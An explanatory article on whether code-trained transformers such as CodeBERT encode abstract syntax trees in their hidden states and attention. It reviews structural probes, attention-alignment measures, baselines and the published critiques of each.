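# Abstract syntax trees in the hidden states of code-trained transformers

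## Code models, syntax trees and probes

A code model is a transformer language model trained wholly or largely on source code and used to search, summarise and write programs. It receives a program as a flat sequence of small pieces of text. A compiler starts with the same text, but its parser arranges the pieces into a tree that records which ones belong together, such as which bracket closes which and which values a plus sign adds. Most code models never receive such a tree, even during training. Researchers have nevertheless recovered much of it from the models' internal vectors, but they disagree about how much this shows about the models.

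Code is convenient for studying this question because its grammar is exact. Reference trees for English come from annotated corpora. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), for instance, use Wall Street Journal text from the Penn Treebank in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, and have to convert its phrase-structure annotations into the kind of tree they need. For Python or Go, a parser applies fixed rules and returns the same tree every time, for as many functions as one can download. A predicted tree can then be marked wrong if it differs from the parser's, without depending on an annotator's judgment. The parser's tree is still correct only under a particular grammar. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2020) note in *GraphCodeBERT* that the syntax tree of a piece of code, unlike the flow of values between its variables, depends on the choice of abstract grammar.

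### From text to hidden states

The example throughout is the expression `f(a) + b`, which calls a function `f` on `a` and adds `b` to the result. A parser reads it as six tokens: `f`, `(`, `a`, `)`, `+` and `b`.

Byte-pair encoding builds a transformer's vocabulary out of pieces of words, so a long name such as `max_value` may reach the model as several subword tokens. But the syntax tree has a single leaf for `max_value`, and the experiments need one vector per leaf. *AST-Probe* (Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues, 2022) and *What Do They Capture?* (Wan, Sui and colleagues, 2022) both average the subword vectors to get that vector. The experimenters add this step for convenience, and no layer of the model computes the average.

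Inside the model, each subword token starts as an embedding, a learned vector that depends only on which token it is, plus a vector for its position. Each layer then updates these vectors in turn. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Most of the papers call it a "hidden representation". Wan and colleagues also call it a "contextual word embedding", which is easy to confuse with the embeddings that enter the first layer. The two models they study, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, each have 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers. If none of the six tokens in `f(a) + b` is split into subwords, each model produces 72 hidden states for the expression.

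A layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, 12 per layer in these models. A head determines how much each token draws on the others. It converts each token's current vector into three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It scores a pair of tokens *i* and *j* by the dot product of *i*'s query with *j*'s key, divided by a constant that depends on the vectors' dimension. A softmax turns the scores for *i* into positive weights that sum to 1, and the head's output for *i* is the weighted sum of all the values. The second part, a feed-forward network, processes each token's vector separately, so attention is the only step that passes information between tokens. For example, any information in the hidden state of `f` about the closing bracket three places later came through an attention head.

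In CodeBERT and related models, each token can attend to tokens on both sides, but in GPT-style models it can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state of `f` in a GPT-style model therefore cannot contain information from the bracket after it.

Each part of a layer adds its output to the vector that went in. Vigneaux and colleagues describe the result as a running vector for each token, the *residual stream*, which every attention and feed-forward block reads from and adds back into. Hidden states are snapshots of it. The picture of a running sum fits some transformers better than others, because of layer normalisation (LN below), an operation that subtracts a vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and then applies a learned scale and shift. With *x* for a token's vector, the two common arrangements are:

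```
GPT-2:     x ← x + Attention(LN(x))     then   x ← x + FeedForward(LN(x))
CodeBERT:  x ← LN(x + Attention(x))     then   x ← LN(x + FeedForward(x))
```

According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), the GPT-2 order is now standard because the older order makes training unstable. With the GPT-2 order, a hidden state is exactly the sum of the starting embedding and the output of every block so far. CodeBERT-style models normalise after each addition, which rescales everything added up to that point, so their residual stream is not a plain running sum.

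Whether the vectors are normalised probably matters little for the experiments. When Vigneaux and colleagues trained probes on GPT-2's vectors for English text, the best probe recovered 77.55% of the correct tree links from the raw vectors and 77.41% from normalised copies.

### Syntax trees

An abstract syntax tree (AST) is the tree of labelled grammatical units that a parser assigns to a piece of code, with the code's tokens as leaves. For the example it looks like this:

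```
binary_operator
├── call
│   ├── f
│   └── argument_list
│       ├── (
│       ├── a
│       └── )
├── +
└── b
```

The labels come from tree-sitter, an open-source parser for many programming languages. *Getting started with tree-sitter* shows Python output with the same node names. A full parse would also wrap the expression in an `expression_statement` and a `module`, which are omitted here.

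Tree-sitter's documentation, *Basic Parsing*, describes the parser's output as a *concrete* syntax tree, which has a node for every token, including commas and parentheses. An abstract syntax tree (AST) leaves out the less important details. A program can get something close to an AST from tree-sitter by skipping the "anonymous" nodes, which the grammar writes as bare strings such as `"("`. The probing papers use the term AST, but the trees they try to recover are close to full parse trees, with punctuation included. The punctuation makes these trees considerably easier to recover. In Python, for example, an opening bracket straight after a function's name starts an argument list.

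Every non-leaf node of the tree gives one constituent, which consists of the node's label together with the first and last token it covers. With the tokens numbered from 1 to 6, the example has three:

| Label | Tokens covered | Text |
|---|---|---|
| `binary_operator` | 1 to 6 | `f(a) + b` |
| `call` | 1 to 4 | `f(a)` |
| `argument_list` | 2 to 4 | `(a)` |

Trees built from nested, labelled spans like these are constituency trees. Much of the earlier work on English used dependency trees, whose only nodes are the words themselves, linked to one another. In "She reads long books", "reads" links to "she" and "books", and "books" links to "long". Hernández López and colleagues stress the difference because an AST contains labelled nodes that appear nowhere in the input. For example, no token in `f(a) + b` is `argument_list`, so a method that only predicts links between words cannot produce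 that label or place a node for it.

### Probes and their baselines

A probe is a small model trained to predict some property of the input from the hidden states of a larger model. The larger model's weights are frozen, meaning they stay fixed while the probe is trained. If the probe predicts the property well on code it was not trained on, that is evidence that the hidden states contain information about it.

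The first probes for code models tested for simple properties. Karmakar and Robbes, whose work Hernández López and colleagues review, predicted the length of a snippet and its cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through it. Two later designs test for the syntax tree itself. Wan and colleagues use the structural probe, borrowed from research on English, to predict how far apart two tokens are in the tree. The AST-Probe recovers a labelled tree from a low-dimensional part of the hidden-state space called the syntactic subspace.

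A probe can learn syntax from its own training data instead of reading it from the model's hidden states. Hernández López and colleagues train theirs on 20,000 snippets per programming language, each paired with the correct tree, which could be enough to teach the probe a fair amount of Python's grammar. Keeping the probe small limits this but does not rule it out. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without the same probe's score on vectors that should contain less syntax.

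In the simplest baseline, the probe receives only the word embeddings from below the first layer. These vectors identify each token but contain nothing about its neighbours. A probe can still use them, since `+` alone strongly suggests a `binary_operator`. Any improvement at higher layers must then come from mixing information between tokens. Both 2022 studies include this baseline, under the name CodeBERT-0.

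But mixing information from across the snippet might help even if the mixing were arbitrary, so Hernández López and colleagues add a model with random weights. It keeps CodeBERT's trained embeddings but gives all the layers above them random values, so its hidden states combine information from the whole snippet in a way that training has not shaped. The gap between this model and the real CodeBERT is the best available measure of what training put into the layers. It doesn't show whether CodeBERT relies on that information when it predicts code, which takes a different kind of experiment to test.

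### Scoring a predicted tree

Hernández López and colleagues compare a predicted tree with the correct one using constituent F1, a standard score for English parsers. Precision (P) is the share of predicted constituents that are also in the correct tree, and recall (R) is the share of constituents in the correct tree that are also in the predicted one. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either one is low.

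Suppose a probe returns four constituents for `f(a) + b`:

- `binary_operator`, tokens 1 to 6
- `call`, tokens 1 to 4
- `parenthesized_expression`, tokens 2 to 4
- `argument_list`, tokens 3 to 4

The first two predicted constituents match the correct tree. The third covers the right tokens but has the wrong label, and the fourth has the right label but starts one token late, so neither counts as a match. Precision is therefore 2/4, recall is 2/3, and F1 is 4/7, or about 0.57.

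The measure is just as strict about labels that are nearly right. In the AST-Probe paper's example, the probe finds the exact span of an assignment but labels it `augmented_assignment`, the node for statements such as `c += 1`, so the constituent counts as wrong. Two nodes that cover the same tokens, such as an `expression_statement` and the `assignment` inside it, count separately. Wan and colleagues also report an F1 for trees, but they compute it over pairs of leaves and ignore most of the labelling, so their figures are not directly comparable with those of the AST-Probe.

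### The models and the data

Both 2022 studies start from CodeBERT (Feng, Guo et al., *CodeBERT*, 2020), which has the same architecture as RoBERTa-base and 125 million parameters, small by current standards. The researchers trained it on functions in six programming languages together with their English documentation, using two tasks that don't involve syntax trees. In one, the model fills in the 15% of tokens that the researchers have masked. In the other, it detects tokens that a simpler model has replaced with plausible alternatives.

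RoBERTa is a model of English trained without any code corpus. The probing studies use it as another control, since a tree that can be recovered as accurately from RoBERTa as from CodeBERT cannot owe much to training on code. The comparison is imperfect because the best version of CodeBERT that Feng and colleagues report started from RoBERTa's weights.

GraphCodeBERT extends CodeBERT with data flow, a graph that records where the value of each variable comes from. For `v = f(a) + b`, the graph has links from `a` and `b` to `v`. During training, the researchers remove some links and the model has to restore them. Guo and colleagues decided against using the AST directly because they considered it needlessly deep, but they extracted the data flow from a tree-sitter AST. Some information about syntax therefore reaches GraphCodeBERT indirectly, so recovering a tree from its hidden states is weaker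 evidence than recovering one from CodeBERT's that a model can learn syntax from flat text alone.

*CodeT5* (2021) presents an encoder-decoder model, in which one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output. Its training makes special use of the names programmers give to variables and functions. The AST-Probe experiments test only the encoder. They also include CodeBERTa, a smaller model with six layers, which is different from CodeBERT despite the similar name.

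All four code models were trained on CodeSearchNet, a dataset that Husain, Wu and colleagues (2019) collected from open-source GitHub projects and described in *CodeSearchNet Challenge*. It contains about 6 million functions in Go, Java, JavaScript, PHP, Python and Ruby, about 2 million of them with documentation. CodeT5 was also trained on additional code in C and C#. The probing studies take their snippets from CodeSearchNet too, and Wan and colleagues draw the 5,000 snippets for their attention analysis from its training portion. The models may well have seen some of this code in training, though not the trees that the probes have to predict. Scores could therefore still be somewhat higher on familiar functions than on code that is new to the model.

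## Predicting tree distances from hidden states

A syntax tree consists of nodes and edges, while hidden states are vectors, so a probe for trees needs a quantity that both have. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, chose distance. The distance between two words in a tree is the number of edges on the path between them, and the distance between two vectors is the straight-line distance. Their structural probe, built for English dependency trees, tested whether a single linear transformation could make the vector distances match the tree distances in every sentence.

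### The structural probe

The whole probe is one matrix, *B*. It has a column for each number in a hidden state (768 for CodeBERT) and *k* rows, so multiplying a hidden state by *B* gives a vector of *k* numbers. For tokens *i* and *j*, the predicted tree distance is the squared length of the difference between their transformed vectors:

```
predicted distance(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²
```

Training looks for the *B* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

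```
Σ_s  (1/|s|²)  Σ_i,j  | d_T(i, j) − ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² |
```

Here *s* runs over the training sentences, |*s*| is the number of words in a sentence, and *d_T*(*i*, *j*) is the number of edges between words *i* and *j* in the correct tree. If two words are 3 edges apart and the probe predicts 2.2, the pair adds 0.8 to the inner sum. Dividing by |*s*|² keeps long sentences, which have far more pairs, from dominating the total. Each layer has its own *B*.

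A linear map can stretch, shrink, mix or discard directions in the hidden-state space, but it cannot compute anything more complicated. The same *B* also has to work for every sentence. Hewitt and Manning expected a deep network to parse more accurately than their probe, but they wanted to test the stricter claim that the layout of the vectors already follows the tree. They tried the probe on two English models, BERT (the transformer on which RoBERTa is based) and ELMo (an older recurrent network). Raising *k* above 64 or 128 did not improve the results further for either model, so the tree seems to occupy a fairly small part of the space.

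Hewitt and Manning squared the distance because it worked better, without knowing why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) gives a mathematical reason, which is that plain distances can't match the distances in some trees. If a word has three children in a dependency tree, each child is 1 from the parent and 2 from the other children. With plain distances, the parent must then be at the midpoint between the first and second children, and also at the midpoint between the first and third. This puts the second and third children in the same spot, although they should be 2 apart.

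Squared distances avoid the problem because they can match path lengths in a tree exactly. If every edge has length 1 and a direction perpendicular to all the others, then by Pythagoras's theorem the two ends of a path of *m* edges are √*m* apart, so their squared distance is *m*. The AST of `f(a) + b` has nine nodes and eight edges, so eight dimensions are enough for it. Coenen and colleagues showed that the construction still works approximately when each edge gets a random direction, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

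The method has since been used beyond syntax. In *H-Probes*, Dawes, Sharma and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar probe, using plain distances, to larger models that were finding paths through trees or solving arithmetic word problems. They compared it with a baseline with the trees' nodes shuffled.

### From distances back to a tree

The distances between all pairs of words determine a dependency tree, apart from the direction of each edge, because two words share an edge exactly when their distance is 1.

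Wan and colleagues repeat this argument for code, but it doesn't carry over directly. Code tokens are the leaves of an AST, and any path between two leaves passes through at least one labelled node, so no two tokens are ever 1 apart. In `f(a) + b` the distances are 2, 3 and 4:

| | `f` | `(` | `a` | `)` | `+` | `b` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `f` | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| `(` | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
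| `a` | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| `)` | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| `+` | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| `b` | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

This table still determines most of the tree. Two tokens at distance 2 must have the same parent, so `(`, `a` and `)` share one parent, and `+` and `b` share another. Each parent is one edge closer than its tokens to everything outside the group. The two parents are therefore 2 edges apart, and each is 2 edges from `f`, so `f` and both parents connect to one central node.

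The table does not show which node is the root. If the root is the parent of `+` and `b`, the tree is the correct AST, in which `f` and `(a)` form a call. If the root is the central node, `f` stands alone beside two groups, `(a)` and `+ b`. Both trees have the same fifteen distances. In each, `f` is 3 edges from both its argument `a` and the other operand `b`, so even a perfect distance probe would not reveal which of the two `f` belongs with.

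Hewitt and Manning also had a depth probe, which could distinguish the correct AST from the wrong one. It uses a matrix *B*, trained so that ‖*Bh*‖² matches the depth of the word with hidden state *h*, where depth is the number of edges between the word and the root. In the correct AST, `+` and `b` have depth 1 and `f` has depth 2, while in the wrong one `f` has depth 1 and `+` and `b` have depth 2. Wan and colleagues used only the distance probe.

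Edge counts also don't include labels. The expression `f(a).b`, which looks up the attribute `b` of whatever `f(a)` returns, has an AST of the same shape and therefore the same table of distances, even though its top node is `attribute` and it has a dot in place of the plus sign. Hernández López and colleagues give this as a reason for designing a new probe, and say the method of Wan and colleagues could recover unlabelled trees at most.

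### Results for CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT

Wan and colleagues trained the probe on hidden states from every layer of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, for code in Python, Java and PHP. They kept the loss function but replaced the dependency distances with the number of edges between leaves of the AST. The training snippets had at most 100 tokens.

They scored the probe with the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings. It is 1 if the predicted distances are in the same order as the true ones, whatever their sizes, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Following Hewitt and Manning, they averaged the correlations over snippets of the same length and then over lengths from 5 to 50. A function of fifty tokens is short, though a sentence of fifty words is long in English, so the scores give little evidence of how well the probe works on code of the length that programmers usually write.

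The table shows their results for Python below the English ones from Hewitt and Manning:

| Input to the probe, or baseline | Language | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| ELMo's word embeddings, without position | English | 0.44 |
| Word order alone, no probe | English | 0.58 |
| Random-weight network on those embeddings | English | 0.73 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | English | 0.83 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | English | 0.85 |
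| CodeBERT, embeddings below layer 1 | Python | 0.60 |
| CodeBERT, layer 1 | Python | 0.69 |
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | Python | 0.85 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | Python | 0.86 |

Both code models scored best at layer 5. (The paper's running text gives CodeBERT's score at that layer as 84% instead of 0.85.) GraphCodeBERT scored higher than CodeBERT at every layer and in all three programming languages, which Wan and colleagues take as a sign that building code structure into the training helps. But the lead at layer 5 is only 0.01 or 0.02, and that structure is data flow, which Guo and colleagues had extracted from syntax trees.

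About half of what the probe recovers at layer 5, CodeBERT's best layer, is already available in the embeddings, before any attention head has run. Correlations don't add up like percentages, but the square of a correlation is a rough guide to the share of variation it accounts for. That share is 0.36 for the embeddings and 0.72 for layer 5, where the correlation is 0.85.

Some of that half must come from the tokens themselves, and the rest probably comes from position. If the baseline vectors include the position vector that the model adds to each embedding, the probe can estimate how far apart two tokens are in the text, and tokens that are close in the text tend to be close in the tree. In English, a baseline that links each word only to the next scored 0.58, close to the 0.60 for Python. The comparison is loose because the English trees are dependency trees and because Wan and colleagues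 do not report a word-order baseline for code.

They do not report a random-weight baseline for this probe either, and the English results suggest that one would have mattered. Hewitt and Manning passed ELMo's word embeddings through a recurrent layer the size of ELMo's own but with random weights, and got 0.73. Word order alone gives 0.58 and the trained ELMo 0.83, so the random layer achieved 0.15 of ELMo's 0.25 improvement over word order. In Python, the improvement from CodeBERT's embeddings to its fifth layer is also 0.25. A random transformer mixes information differently from a random recurrent network and might do worse, but some of CodeBERT's improvement could well come from mixing that requires no training.

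When Hewitt and Manning rebuilt whole trees from the predicted distances, the random network did much worse than its correlation suggests. It recovered 59.8% of the correct edges, compared with 77.0% for the trained ELMo and 48.9% for word order, and most of its trees were simple variations on a chain of neighbouring words. A network can therefore get a fairly high correlation without much syntax. The scores for code are good evidence that the middle layers contain more information about the tree than the embeddings do, but they don't show how much of that information CodeBERT learned in training.

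### The objection to edge counts

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, reject predicting tree distances from hidden states. They object to the assumptions that tokens separated by few edges in the tree are close in syntax, and that tokens close in the tree are also close in the model's vector space.

They give an example from CodeBERT against the second assumption. In a short function, the variables `a` and `b` both appear in the condition of an `if` statement, and `a` appears again in a `return` statement. The first `a` is closer to `b` in the tree (2 edges) than to the second `a` (4 edges), but its hidden state is further from that of `b` (a distance of 85.45) than from that of the second `a` (65.78).

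However, these are distances between the original hidden states, and the structural probe hypothesis is only that distances follow the tree after the states are multiplied by *B*. Hewitt explains in *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* (2019), an article that accompanied the paper, that a hidden state has to hold many kinds of information besides syntax, so distances between whole vectors need not follow the tree.

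A made-up example shows how large a difference this can make. Suppose a hidden state had just two numbers, one for the variable's name and one for its place in the tree. The first `a` might be (0, 0), `b` might be (8, 1.4), and the second `a` might be (0, 2). The distance from the first `a` is about 8.1 to `b` and 2 to the second `a`, the same order that Ma and colleagues observed. If *B* discards the first number, the squared distances are about 2 and 4, the correct edge counts. Something similar could easily be true of CodeBERT, because the two occurrences of `a` start from the same word embedding. Multiplying the three hidden states by a trained *B* would test this directly, but Ma and colleagues report only the raw distances.

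Better evidence that the transformation matters comes from English. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues, 2025) compared trained probes with raw distances on BERT-large and two 7-billion-parameter language models. The probes recovered the links between words far more accurately, although they did worse on words far apart in the sentence.

Ma and colleagues also argue that ordinary distances stop working in a space of 768 dimensions because random points there are all nearly the same distance apart (the curse of dimensionality). But their own two distances differ by about 30%. Hewitt and Manning's probe needed only 64 to 128 dimensions, and in the construction by Coenen and colleagues, extra dimensions make it easier to lay out a tree because random directions are then closer to perpendicular.

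The objection to the first assumption is stronger. In a second example from Ma and colleagues, a function's parameter `b` is 4 edges from both another parameter, `c`, and the word `return` in the function's last statement. Most programmers would say that `b` is more closely related to `c` than to `return`. No transformation of the hidden states can fix this, because the problem is in the tree distances that the probe learns to predict. The token `f` in `f(a) + b` is a simpler example of the same problem.

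Taken together, the edge counts between pairs of tokens determine the tree, except for its labels and the choice of top node. An accurate distance probe is therefore evidence that the hidden states contain the tree's unlabelled shape, even if individual counts are poor measures of how closely two tokens are related. A small predicted distance does not show that two tokens have a close grammatical relationship.

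Ma and colleagues stopped predicting distances and instead trained classifiers to predict properties of the tree directly. *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code* (2026), which studies state space models rather than transformers, still tests whether a probe can predict AST distances of 2 to 6 edges, because tokens 5 or 6 edges apart can be very far apart in the text.

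## Comparing attention weights with the syntax tree

Every attention head already produces a number for each pair of tokens, so attention weights can be compared with the tree directly, whereas a distance probe must first be trained on correct trees. Wan and colleagues compared all 144 heads in each of CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT with the AST and concluded that attention aligns strongly with it. Later studies dispute how much their measure shows.

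### Counting the strong weights

Wan and colleagues call a non-leaf node together with its children a *motif structure*, and count two tokens as syntactically related if they have the same parent. The expression `f(a) + b` has four such pairs: the three among `(`, `a` and `)`, and the pair `+` and `b`. The token `f` is in none of them, because its only sibling is the `argument_list` node, which isn't a token. If an attention head links `f` to its argument `a`, that link therefore doesn't count as syntactic.

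A footnote in the paper also excludes tokens that are next to each other in the text. That leaves a single related pair in the example, the two brackets.

For each head, they ran 5,000 snippets through the model, cut off at 512 tokens, and kept only the attention weights above 0.3. They ignored attention to the special markers that the model adds around its input. The score is then a simple share:

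```
              strong weights that connect related tokens
alignment  =  ──────────────────────────────────────────
                         all strong weights
```

If a head has 1,000 weights above 0.3 and 600 of them connect related tokens, its alignment is 60%. The authors dropped heads with fewer than 100 weights above 0.3 as too sparse to score. They took the 0.3 threshold from earlier work on protein models and left the effect of other values for future work.

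The best-aligned head in CodeBERT was head 1 of layer 11, at 67.25%. In GraphCodeBERT it was head 9 of layer 12, at 59%. Both models had their best-aligned heads in the deeper layers. Wan and colleagues attribute this to those layers' greater ability to capture long distances. But the distance probe did best at layer 5.

The paper gives no chance level for these percentages. In `f(a) + b`, one of the ten non-adjacent pairs is related, and the share in a whole function is usually much smaller, so 67% is far more than random pairing would produce. But tokens with the same parent tend to be close together, so a head that mostly attends to nearby tokens will often attend to related ones. The fair comparison would be with pairs at the same distance in the text.

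### Position or content

Wan and colleagues knew that some heads follow position, and computed a variability score to identify them:

```
                 Σ | weight(i, j) − average weight(i, j) |
variability  =   ─────────────────────────────────────────
                          2 × Σ weight(i, j)
```

The average is over all snippets, for the same two positions *i* and *j*. Both sums cover the first ten tokens of every snippet. If a head always attends from the fifth token to the second, its weights never differ from their average, so its variability is 0. If it puts all its weight on the second token in half of the snippets and on the fourth in the other half, both averages are 0.5, every weight differs from its average by 0.5, and the variability is 0.5.

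The best-aligned head, head 1 of layer 11, is content-dependent by this measure. Head 3 of layer 2 mostly attends to the next token, and head 11 of layer 5 spreads its attention almost evenly, with a variability of 0.25.

The score is good at exposing heads that follow a fixed position, but high variability does not mean that a head follows syntax. A head that links each variable to its earlier uses would also vary a lot between snippets. The restriction to ten tokens could also make even a head that followed syntax perfectly look positional, because a Python function nearly always starts with `def`, a name and a bracket.

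### The dispute over the threshold

Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, using 3,000 Python functions and models with 110 million to 3.7 billion parameters. They object that the alignment score measures only precision, the share of strong attention weights that fall on token pairs related in the syntax tree. Related pairs without a strong weight don't affect the score.

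A made-up example shows the difference. Suppose a function has 100 related pairs of tokens, and one head gives these results at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Pairs above it | Related pairs among them | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| 0.05 | 60 | 35 | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.44 |

The head has excellent precision at a threshold of 0.3, but it misses 92 of the 100 related pairs. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 reduces precision but captures far more of the tree.

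The real heads resemble the first row. Anand and colleagues found that the 0.3 threshold discards more than 99.5% of attention values, and that the remaining heads have high precision but very low recall.

The 99.5% figure is less bad than it sounds. A head's weights from any one token sum to 1, so most of them have to be small when the input is long. For a function of 200 tokens, a head has 40,000 weights. If it gave every token one strong link, to the right partner, only 200 weights, or 0.5%, would be above 0.3.

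The low recall is a problem, but some of it is due to the threshold. Each token's attention weights sum to 1, so no more than three can be above 0.3. A call with ten simple arguments has 21 tokens in its argument list, counting brackets and commas, and each is related to the other 20, if we ignore the exclusion of adjacent tokens. One head can therefore find at most 3 of every 20 links in the list, or 15%, however well it follows the syntax. With a threshold of 0.05, the limit would be 19 of 20.

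Anand and colleagues also found that the most precise heads often attend to the next token. Neighbouring tokens frequently have the same parent, so such a head scores well without using syntax. This objection may not apply to the 67.25%, however. If Wan and colleagues followed their own footnote, they never counted links between neighbours as correct, and a next-token head would have scored close to zero. Their best head also has high variability, which a next-token head would not.

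Anand and colleagues used a threshold of 0.05 and the F-score instead of precision, and found that heads capture about 30 to 40% of the syntactic relations and about half of the data-flow relations. This is well short of strong alignment, though a single head's score can understate what its layer captures if the heads specialise in different relations.

They also found that alignment in encoder-only models such as CodeBERT decreases in the last layers, where Wan and colleagues found the best heads. Both results can be right, because a late head with only a few strong weights, most of them connecting related tokens, would have high precision but a low F-score.

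### A score that counts the misses

*CAT-probing* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2022), published two years before this critique, used a measure that penalises missed pairs. Two tokens match if the attention weight between them is above one threshold and their distance in the tree is below another. The CAT-score is the number of matching pairs divided by the number that meet at least one of the two conditions. If the 100 related pairs in the table are those below the distance threshold, the head's CAT-score is 8/102, or 0.08, at the higher attention threshold and 35/125, or 0.28, at the lower one.

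Chen and colleagues took 3,000 examples in each of four languages (Python, Java, JavaScript and Go), removed the token types that receive little attention, and averaged the 12 heads of each layer. GraphCodeBERT scored higher than CodeBERT, and CodeBERT higher than RoBERTa, at almost every layer. Scores generally fell with depth, which Chen and colleagues attribute to attention gradually concentrating on special tokens in the later layers. That concentration would also explain the low recall in those layers.

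These three models ranked in the same order on this measure as they did at writing English summaries of code, which Chen and colleagues take as support for the measure. Three models are too few to establish much, and a fourth, UniXcoder, did not fit the pattern. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its training, which combines three modes.

The trees are also a problem, because Chen and colleagues added an edge between each pair of neighbouring leaves before measuring distances. Tokens that are adjacent in the text therefore always count as close. In `f(a)`, the extra edges cut the distance between `f` and its opening bracket from 3 to 1, which makes them closer than the two brackets are to each other. A head that attends to the next token would get a very good score.

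### Links between keywords and identifiers

A single score can hide which relations a head misses. Anand and colleagues examined this using graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one graph into another. If attention and syntax are both drawn as graphs over the same tokens, each change adds or removes a link, so a small distance means the two graphs largely agree.

They divided the tokens into identifiers (the names of variables and functions) and syntactic tokens such as keywords, operators and brackets. The models' attention reflected relations among identifiers and among syntactic tokens, but largely did not reflect relations between the two groups. They report the same gap in the hidden states.

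The gap matters because many relations in an AST connect tokens from different groups. In the loop header `for x in items:`, all five tokens have the same parent, which makes ten related pairs. Three are among `for`, `in` and the colon, and one is between `x` and `items`. The other six connect a syntactic token to an identifier. A graph with only the first four links would need six edits to match the tree, and it would not show that `x` and `items` belong to the loop.

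This also helps explain why the heads did better on data flow than on syntax. Every data-flow link connects one variable to another, a kind of link that attention reflects well.

### Comparison with a fixed offset

In *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether attention heads do better than position alone. Their dataset, CodeSyntax, has 18,701 Python functions and 13,711 Java functions, none of which CodeBERT saw in training. Each relation runs from a token to a dependent part of the code, such as from a function's name to its arguments or from `if` to `else`.

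An attention head gets a relation right if its largest weight from the first token is on the start of the dependent part. Shen and colleagues picked the model's best head for each type of relation, then averaged the scores across types. The main baseline picks the token a fixed number of places later, using the number that works best for each type. In `f(a)`, for example, the argument is two places after the function's name, so an offset of 2 finds it without any model. A second baseline picks the next occurrence of a given keyword.

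| Method | Python (% correct) | Java (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | 43.6 | 52.7 |
| Offset or keyword, whichever is better | 49.4 | 60.4 |
| CuBERT, a version of BERT trained on code | 39.2 | 39.7 |
| CodeBERT | 33.1 | 36.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on English only | 34.5 | 34.7 |

No model beat the fixed offset, but on English dependency relations the best model beat the best baseline by 17.5 points. Shen and colleagues suggest this is partly because most English relations connect nearby words, whereas some types of relation in code have an average distance of more than 100 tokens.

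The result for RoBERTa is just as hard to reconcile with the claim that code models learn to attend to syntax. RoBERTa scored slightly better than CodeBERT in Python and slightly worse in Java, so training on code made little difference to the scores on this test.

The test is strict because it requires the largest weight to be on one particular token, even though the dependent part may be a block of many lines. Shen and colleagues also tried accepting any token in the block, or only the last one, and report that their findings generally held. Their results are compatible with the variability scores, since a head can depend on content and still find fewer relations than a rule that just counts tokens.

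### The vectors behind the weights

All of these measures use only the attention weights. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) points out that a head's output also depends on the vectors that the weights multiply. For example, a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 contributes 0.2.

Saad and Sharma (2023) applied this to CodeBERT in *Naturalness of Attention* and found that the markers at the start and end of the input receive large weights but contribute little, because their vectors are short. A head's weights must sum to one, so when no token is relevant, weight placed on these markers has little effect on the head's output.

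They then repeated the alignment test on 5,000 Python snippets, replacing each weight with the length of the weighted vector. The table shows the best head in several layers:

| CodeBERT layer | Weights alone | Weighted vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.8% | 83.4% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 76.7% |
| 5 | 34.7% | 63.9% |
| 12 | 37.4% | 48.1% |

The highest figure for weights alone was 67.8%, very close to the 67.25% that Wan and colleagues found. Saad and Sharma assign the 67.8% to layer 10, but they also give 57% for that layer, so they probably mean layer 11. With weighted vectors, layer 2 scores far higher than the deep layers, so whether alignment is best in deep layers depends heavily on what one measures.

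The 83.4% is still a precision, so it has the same weakness as the earlier figures. Saad and Sharma also rescaled the vector lengths to between 0 and 1. Unlike attention weights, these lengths need not sum to 1 for each token, so the same cut-off can keep a very different number of pairs. Their description of the test also doesn't mention excluding adjacent tokens. If they counted neighbours, a next-token head like the one in layer 2 could explain part of the high score there.

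### Larger models and what heads do

Researchers studying larger models have looked more at how values move through a program than at the AST. Ma and colleagues tested whether attention heads in CodeLlama-7b, StarCoder and other models reflect control and data dependence. They compared each head's total weight on related tokens with its total weight on all other tokens, which avoided the need for a threshold.

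Similarly, *Syntax vs. Semantics* (Zhao and Du, 2026) measured the average share of attention that each head in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B directs from a use of a variable to its definitions. A few heads had most of this attention, in both Python and JavaScript. This agrees with Anand and colleagues' finding that attention reflects links between identifiers fairly well, but it provides little evidence about the rest of the tree.

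*TokenScope* (Esmaeili, 2026) describes a newer tool that adds up attention over the expressions, statements and blocks of code that a model is generating. The tool would make it easier to compare attention with the AST in current models, but the paper reports no alignment scores.

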